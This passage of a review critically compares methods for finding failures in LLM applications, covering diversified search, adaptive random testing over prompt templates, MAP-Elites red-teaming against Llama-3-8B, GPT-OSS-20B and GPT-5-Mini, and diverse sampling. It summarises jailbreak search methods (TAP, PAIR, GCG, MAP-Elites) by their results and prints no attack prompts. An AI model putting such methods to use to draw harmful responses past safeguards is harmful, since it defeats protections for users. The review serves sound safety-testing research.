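On the fifth system, BMW's car-control prototype, all three methods reached 95 or 96 percent coverage, and the number of failures they found didn't differ significantly. Across all five systems, average coverage was 78 percent for both the diversified search and random testing, and 72 percent for the plain search.

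The tie between diversified search and random testing depends on how Sorokin and colleagues define coverage, so it may be a less poor result for diversity than it looks. They pooled the failures from all the methods and clustered them by the embeddings of the request and the response. For each configuration and run, they took the smallest number of failures found by any method, drew that many from every other method, and calculated the share of clusters that each sample reached. They repeated the draw 20 times and averaged the results.

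This definition measures the variety within a fixed number of failures, not how many types a method finds in two hours. Suppose there are 20 equally common types of failure, and in two hours random testing finds 25 failures while a guided search finds 50 with the same spread across types. A sample of 25 failures from either method would cover about 72 percent of the types, but all 50 from the guided search would cover about 92 percent. Diversified search found more failures than random testing on most systems, so it probably found more types in the same time, even where the coverage scores were equal.

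The same reasoning weakens the case for diversified search over plain search. Sorokin and colleagues conclude that diversification finds fewer failures but more types. But in the safety tests, plain search found 207 failures per run and diversified search found 120, so the full set from plain search could contain as many types or more. Counting the clusters in each method's full set would show which finds more types.

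Coverage also depends on the methods being compared, because it is measured against only the failure types that at least one of them found. The clustering uses the text of the request, so one fault that affects requests for both restaurants and hospitals could count as two types. Some recorded failures are probably judging errors. The judge that scored navigation responses had an F1 score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect, and a search for failing tests will also favor tests that the judge wrongly marks as failures.

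Sorokin and colleagues also ran a method designed to cover combinations of four input features at a time. On the open-source car-control system, it found 57 failures, compared with 25 for random testing, but those failures were not more varied. Its coverage was 28 percent, compared with random testing's 54 percent.

### Spreading out the inputs to 46 prompt templates

*Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* makes a cleaner comparison with random testing. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo applied adaptive random testing to 46 prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with gaps for the user's input. The tasks included arithmetic, logic puzzles and sorting reviews, and the models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The method drew its candidates from each task's pool of up to 100 or 1,000 inputs with known answers, instead of generating new ones.

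They scored each order of tests by how early the failures appeared. A random order scores about 50. If ten of 100 inputs fail and all ten come first, the score is 95. They tried several distances, and the best version of the method used normalized compression distance:

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

C is a text's compressed size, and xy is the two texts joined together. The distance is small when one text helps to compress the other.

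On average this version scored 7.24 percent higher than a random order, which is only about 3.6 points. The average hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Random order | Compression distance | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions to a destination | 48.3 | 82.6 | 48.7 |
| Counting objects | 50.6 | 60.3 | 26.1 |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries by category | 50.1 | 51.9 | 66.6 |
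| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 53.1 | 43.6 | 48.6 |
| Logic puzzles with three objects | 49.9 | 35.6 | 45.5 |

Compression distance did worse than random on 17 of the 46 tasks, though often by less than a point. Embedding distance, which is meant to reflect meaning, did not significantly beat a random order overall, and on the object-counting task it found failures much later. Two lists of household items can have nearly the same embedding even if one has twice as many objects, and the number of objects may be what causes the error. A distance measure should reflect what makes the task hard, which isn't always the topic of the text.

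Choosing 500 of 1,000 inputs by compression distance took 67 seconds, or about 0.13 seconds per chosen input. A language model usually takes much longer than that to respond, so the computation that Arcuri and Briand objected to in 2011 was not a problem here.

But the score counts failing inputs rather than distinct failures. Yoon and colleagues argue that developers benefit from seeing several similar failures, because they reveal a pattern. In one variant they measured distance only from past tests that had passed, so the search could stay near a failure. This improved the score on 32 of the 46 tasks, by 0.96 percent on average. A tester who wants distinct failures would regard some of that improvement as repetition. The method did produce more varied outputs, with 9.5 percent more unique words than random selection, but these outputs included the models' reasoning as well as their answers.

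### A random baseline that hardly explores

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, report a much larger advantage over random testing. They ran MAP-Elites on a grid of 625 cells defined by two attributes of a prompt's framing. Every method had 15,000 queries for each of three models. A cell counted as failing if its stored prompt drew a response with a harm score above 0.5.

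| Method | Llama-3-8B: cells filled | Failing | GPT-OSS-20B: cells filled | Failing | GPT-5-Mini: cells filled | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5% | 30 | 1% | 3 | 9% | 0 |
| TAP | 42% | 255 | 26% | 68 | 30% | 0 |
| PAIR | 61% | 291 | 63% | 73 | 59% | 0 |
| MAP-Elites | 63% | 370 | 36% | 146 | 72% | 0 |

TAP and PAIR are reward-seeking methods in which one language model keeps revising a prompt until it works. The table omits a fifth method, GCG, because its figures for Llama-3-8B are inconsistent. Munshi and colleagues report 173 failing cells but coverage of 7.2 percent, which is 45 cells.

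MAP-Elites had the most failing cells on the two models that had any failures. Its lead over PAIR was modest on Llama-3-8B, but on GPT-OSS-20B it had twice as many failing cells, even though PAIR filled far more cells overall. The number of filled cells predicted failures poorly. On GPT-5-Mini, MAP-Elites filled 72 percent of the grid without finding a failure.

The random method reached only 33 of the 625 cells on Llama-3-8B after 15,000 queries. A method that picked cells evenly and wrote a prompt for each would have reached nearly all of them, unless many are impossible to fill, so the random prompts must have been very alike. Sorokin and colleagues drew the features of their random tests evenly, which helps explain why random testing did much better in their experiment. On Llama-3-8B, 30 of the 33 cells that random prompts reached were failing (91 percent), compared with 94 percent of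 the cells that MAP-Elites reached. Nearly all of MAP-Elites' advantage on this model therefore came from reaching more cells.

The grid describes prompts, so 370 failing cells aren't necessarily 370 distinct failures. If a model fails in 94 percent of the cells, the framing of the prompt evidently makes little difference, and many of those cells may contain the same failure. The judges scored every response on ten categories of harm, so counting the categories among the failing cells would have better shown how the failures differed.

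### What about the model's own likelihoods?

None of these experiments compares diversity-seeking search with repeated sampling from the target model on realistic prompts. Munshi and colleagues used random prompts and Sorokin and colleagues used random features, neither of which follow the distribution of real users' requests. Yoon and colleagues took their inputs from benchmarks. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, the untrained attacker samples prompts according to its own likelihoods, rather than sampling responses according to the target's.

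No published study seems to have directly compared seeking diversity with sampling by likelihood by giving both equal budgets and counting the distinct failing responses each finds. The literature is large and fast-moving, though, so such a study could easily have been missed.

Repeated sampling might be a strong alternative to searching for diversity, even though the experiment comparing them is missing. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each request, they found many failures that a single greedy response had not revealed. A diversity search that tries each prompt only once can miss such failures, even if it fills every cell of its grid.

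Some studies have compared ways of drawing varied responses to the same prompt, though most did not look for failures. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared three methods with equal budgets: sampling responses independently, asking for several responses at once, and asking for one response at a time while showing the model its earlier ones. The two methods that gave the model access to its other responses produced more variety than independent sampling, at similar quality.

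This advantage can depend on how many samples are drawn. In machine translation, *Ladders in Chaos* (2026) found that about 90 percent of second translations exactly repeated the first when the model sampled independently, compared with almost none when it was given the first translation. In later rounds, however, the model repeated itself more often when given its earlier translations than when sampling independently. A comparison with only a few samples could therefore favour a method that does worse in a long test run.

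The closest thing to a count of distinct failures comes from school mathematics problems. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of getting ten solutions to a problem from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Each problem has one correct answer, so any other answer in the set is wrong. The expected number of distinct wrong answers is therefore the average number of distinct answers minus the share of sets that include the correct one:

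| Method | Correct solutions | Distinct answers per set | Sets with a correct answer | Distinct wrong answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 68% | 1.54 | 92.5% | 0.6 |
| PoolDPP, which picks a varied subset | 57% | 1.70 | 91.5% | 0.8 |
| SBS, the most varied method | 67% | 2.91 | 93.8% | 2.0 |

SBS made mistakes about as often as ordinary sampling but produced roughly three times as many distinct wrong answers. PoolDPP made more mistakes than either but added little variety. These results support the idea that a sampling method can find more distinct failures without failing more often.

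The experiment covers only 50 problems and one model. The methods drew on pools of 100 solutions for each problem, so the number of model calls behind each set of ten may not be equal. Two different wrong numbers can also come from the same reasoning error, and counting final answers would count them as separate failures.
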